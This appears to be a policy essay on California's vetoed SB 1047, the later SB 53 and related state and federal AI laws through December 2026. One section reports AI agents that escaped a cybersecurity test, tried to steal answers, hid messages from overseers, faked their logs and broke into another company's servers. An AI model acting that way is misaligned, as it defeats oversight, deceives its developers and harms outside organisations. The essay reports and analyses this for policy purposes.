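Li called the bill's threshold "arbitrary", and Midha called a fixed number of operations "completely flawed". Midha argued that algorithms improve, so smaller models would soon match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations, and he feared that the rule would then spread to startups. That does not follow, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the law.

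Midha objected that nobody knew whether this figure included salaries, data or earlier training runs, but the final text counted only computing power.

Andreessen Horowitz mistakenly cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the law's reach was already growing. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model. The three models had used that much computing in their original training, for which the threshold was more than three times higher.

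The threshold was more likely to miss dangerous models than to catch harmless startups. Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ball explained to Rozenshtein and colleagues that these models gained ability from the computing power they used to answer questions, which the bill did not count. He thought the smallest, o1-mini, might be far below the threshold, even though it was among the best models on mathematics tests. This was good evidence for Newsom's view that size is an imperfect guide to risk.

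Supporters had chosen to regulate models by size partly to spare small companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping it easy for startups to enter the market. Mowshowitz added that regulating how models are used instead would not prevent catastrophes, because developers have little control over what people do with a capable model once it is public.

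The critics disagreed about the alternative to SB 1047. Ng wanted rules for applications. Ball welcomed the veto but warned in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) that such rules lead to "regulatory neuroticism", with officials documenting every use of AI whether or not it matters. His example was Newsom's order requiring companies that bid for state contracts to list their uses of generative AI. Rozenshtein thought regulation by sector was the only realistic future, and pointed out that lawyers already have to check that the cases they cite exist.

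### The four arguments beside the veto message

| Argument | Accuracy against the final bill | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would harm open-weight models | The shutdown claim was false. Whether liability would have discouraged releases was disputed. | Not mentioned |
| The bill would burden "little tech" | The jail claim was false, and small fine-tuners had no duties. Indirect harm was possible. | Not mentioned, apart from a general concern for innovation |
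| Safety rules belong to Congress | A matter of opinion, though the bill gave way to federal law. | Rejected |
| Size is a poor measure of risk | Disputed, with some support from o1. | Adopted |

The one argument Newsom adopted, that the bill left out smaller models, fits badly with the campaign for startups. Pelosi nevertheless thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Mowshowitz. Piper doubted that anyone in California believed the bill's narrowness was his real reason for the veto. Ball took at face value at least Newsom's stated intention to regulate AI further.

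Where the veto message matches an opponent's argument, we can conclude that Newsom knew the argument and was willing to defend it in public, but not that it changed his mind. Even if he had decided on a veto for other reasons, he would still have needed a written objection, and this one let him oppose the bill while sounding tougher on safety than its author.

The arguments about startups and open models probably influenced Newsom more than his veto message suggests. Mowshowitz recalls that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" less than two weeks before the veto, and took him to mean the effect on small companies. That sounds much like the argument Li and Andreessen Horowitz made. Newsom may have believed it and left it out of the message because Wiener could easily have answered that small companies were exempt.

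The federal argument probably influenced Newsom least, since he made a point of rejecting it and keeping California free to act. The argument about model size is the hardest to judge from the veto message alone. If it was decisive, he should have been reluctant to sign any later law that singled out models by the computing power used to train them.

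## What lessons were drawn, and how have they held up?

On 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt to regulate the most capable AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, so it also does not cover the smaller, specialized models that Newsom had worried about in his veto message. The bills differ far more in what they require of developers, and Wiener also took a different approach to passing SB 53.

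### What supporters changed after 2024

Nine days after the veto, Kohler and Klaus recommended that future bills keep what they called SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. Companies would work out their own safety practices, and the law would make them disclose enough for outsiders to check. They wanted a mandatory minimum of transparency and diligence. They thought people should argue less about whether to impose liability, which already existed under tort law, and more about which precautions would satisfy that law. They also thought independent audits deserved more attention than they had received.

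The lessons Wiener drew are easiest to see in SB 53. He had to guess at the governor's objections in 2024, but in 2025 he based his bill on the findings of the governor's own experts, and Senator Wiener's office's *What They Are Saying* promoted it as enacting their recommendations. He left out the duty of reasonable care and the kill switch and asked mainly for disclosure, which responded to the governor's complaint about a lack of evidence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called this "evidence-generating policy", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

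The coalition also grew for SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, among the bill's supporters. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

But SB 1047 had union support too, and the bigger change was among the opponents. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed two opponents and three business groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. These were trade associations that each speak for many companies, so the real difference was smaller than the counts imply, but industry plainly fought SB 53 less hard.

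### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom's expert group, led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also recommended requiring developers to report dangerous incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Because Li had been the best-known academic critic of SB 1047, opponents could not easily dismiss the report as the work of alarmists.

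The group was wary of relying on a single threshold. It wanted lawmakers to be able to change the numbers as the technology developed, and to replace computing power with another measure if necessary. SB 53 follows this advice weakly. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Although Newsom had asked for adaptability in his veto message, SB 53 is harder to adapt than SB 1047, which a state agency and a board could have updated.

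SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a much shorter report.

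Late amendments weakened the bill between July 2025 and its passage. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, but nobody claimed credit for individual edits. Outside auditing had been one of the expert report's main recommendations, so basing the bill on the experts' views did not protect everything they had asked for.

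SB 53 passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Its margin was much wider than SB 1047's in the Assembly and the same in the Senate.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the largest fines were 10 to 30 percent of the cost of training compute | No such duty; fines of up to $1 million, for example for breaking the company's own framework |
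| Shutdown | Required for copies under the developer's control | Not required |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if an incident raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who warned the attorney general or labor commissioner | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |
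| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Pelosi and eight other House Democrats | Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group; CalChamber, TechNet and another trade group unless amended |

SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude thousands of junior and mid-level staff, freelancers and temporary workers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from their published frameworks and gives officials no right to see what they removed. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full text, so on this point officials must take more on trust under SB 53.

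### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes that was tougher than SB 53. The September 2025 version would have required reports of incidents that merely raised the risk of serious harm, given officials access to most redacted material, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses.

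New York narrowed its RAISE Act before finalizing it, bringing it closer to California's SB 53. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026. However, New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

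Illinois adopted an audit requirement that California had given up twice, which suggests that audits were politically possible in some states. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, Morrison Foerster reported that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, two years after SB 1047's would have started.

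As more states passed laws, the industry put more effort into preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress included a moratorium on state AI rules in Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported. Congress dropped the moratorium before passing the package. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. SB 53 grants a little of this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard that is at least as strict.

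Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) denounced it the same day. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

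The following month Wiener recommended SB 53 as a national standard while in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In March the White House published its own framework for legislation, which Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called "essentially a wish list".

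By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which SB 1047 did not. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three has passed. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 told California to leave the subject to them, but Congress has not yet passed an alternative.

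Both sides also put money into elections. To resist regulation, Meta launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Wiener ran for Pelosi's House seat in 2026, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting him, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

After the November midterms, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but doubted that AI had decided many races. Opposing the AI industry may now be less risky for politicians than it looked in 2024.

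### The first test of SB 53

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, they tried to steal the answers. They exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages on a message board, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations.

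The hack was close to what SB 1047's supporters had warned about, although nobody died and the damage was far from catastrophic. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold".

The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents faked their logs during a test of hacking, not of deception, so the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

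Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right. The bill's examples of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the bill did not require an injury. But a reportable incident also had to raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that stealing test answers from Hugging Face did not.

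The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers the company chose to let in. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to check whether OpenAI was following its safety protocol. An audit might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI could not have stopped the auditor from examining its compliance.

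Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". That was a poor result after seven months for a law whose main purpose is to produce information.

### Newsom takes up the kill switch

Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave his agencies until 16 November to study the feasibility and likely effects of four changes to state law:

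- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large developers to carry out periodic audits
- having such organizations verify the safety documents that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- making companies report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that SB 1047 had contained some version of most of these ideas. The order even called the shutdown requirement by its popular name, which opponents had used to frighten people in 2024. It imposed no new duties on developers, but it set 2027 deadlines for carrying out two laws Newsom had just signed, one on verification organizations and one on a registry of AI auditors.

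By then, several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down AI development, and OpenAI was asking for a stronger SB 53. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate in 2028, could now support tougher rules without opposing the whole industry.

On 18 November Newsom's administration released an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which in some respects goes well beyond SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court for one.

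The report also proposes a reserve power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A campaign site, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, quotes the report's statement that "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", but urges lawmakers to impose one anyway.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he has little time to turn any of this into law. In late November he said he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom announced that day that he would instead issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing to carry out the bills before they passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive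 Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium is closer to what the campaigners wanted than to the governor's report. The bills do not depend on Newsom, because his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

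### Has Newsom abandoned his own standard?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, accused Newsom of abandoning his veto message's standard of evidence in an earlier order, issued in March 2026, on companies that sell AI to the state. The order told agencies to develop certifications covering matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy" but did not define those terms. R Street complained that a tool for summarizing meeting notes would face the same standards as one for predictive policing, although Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring how companies use a system.

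That criticism of the March order is fair, but it applies less well to what Newsom did in the fall. By September he had an expert report and several documented incidents, and he asked for a feasibility study before proposing changes. He still did not say what evidence would have satisfied him in 2024, so it is hard to tell whether his standard was met or he quietly dropped it.

R Street also objected that Newsom was making rules by executive order, without the hearings and votes that SB 1047 had gone through. The objection applies more clearly to his December plan, though until the legislature passed the new bills, agencies could only prepare for them.

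### A foundation or a two-year delay?

Newsom's spokesperson defended the compromise, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also describes the law as a first step that California will have to strengthen, and notes that it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. One co-author, Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

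A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored both bills, thought California could have been working out how to run mandatory audits by now. Bores called the veto a mistake. Lofgren and Khanna, who had signed the congressional letter against SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

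The estimate of a two-year delay roughly matches the dates. SB 1047's shutdown and incident rules would have applied from 2025, and California is unlikely to have equivalents before 2027. But the estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have survived lawsuits and that a tougher California law would not have helped the industry persuade Congress to preempt state laws. New York and Illinois might also have been slower to copy a tougher law.

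Asking for less got SB 53 passed and made it easier for other states to follow, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the first serious incident, an attack. Newsom proposed revising the law after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and much of what he proposed had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed. This weakens the case for the compromise, because SB 53 did not give California the information it needed to see that the law should be revised.
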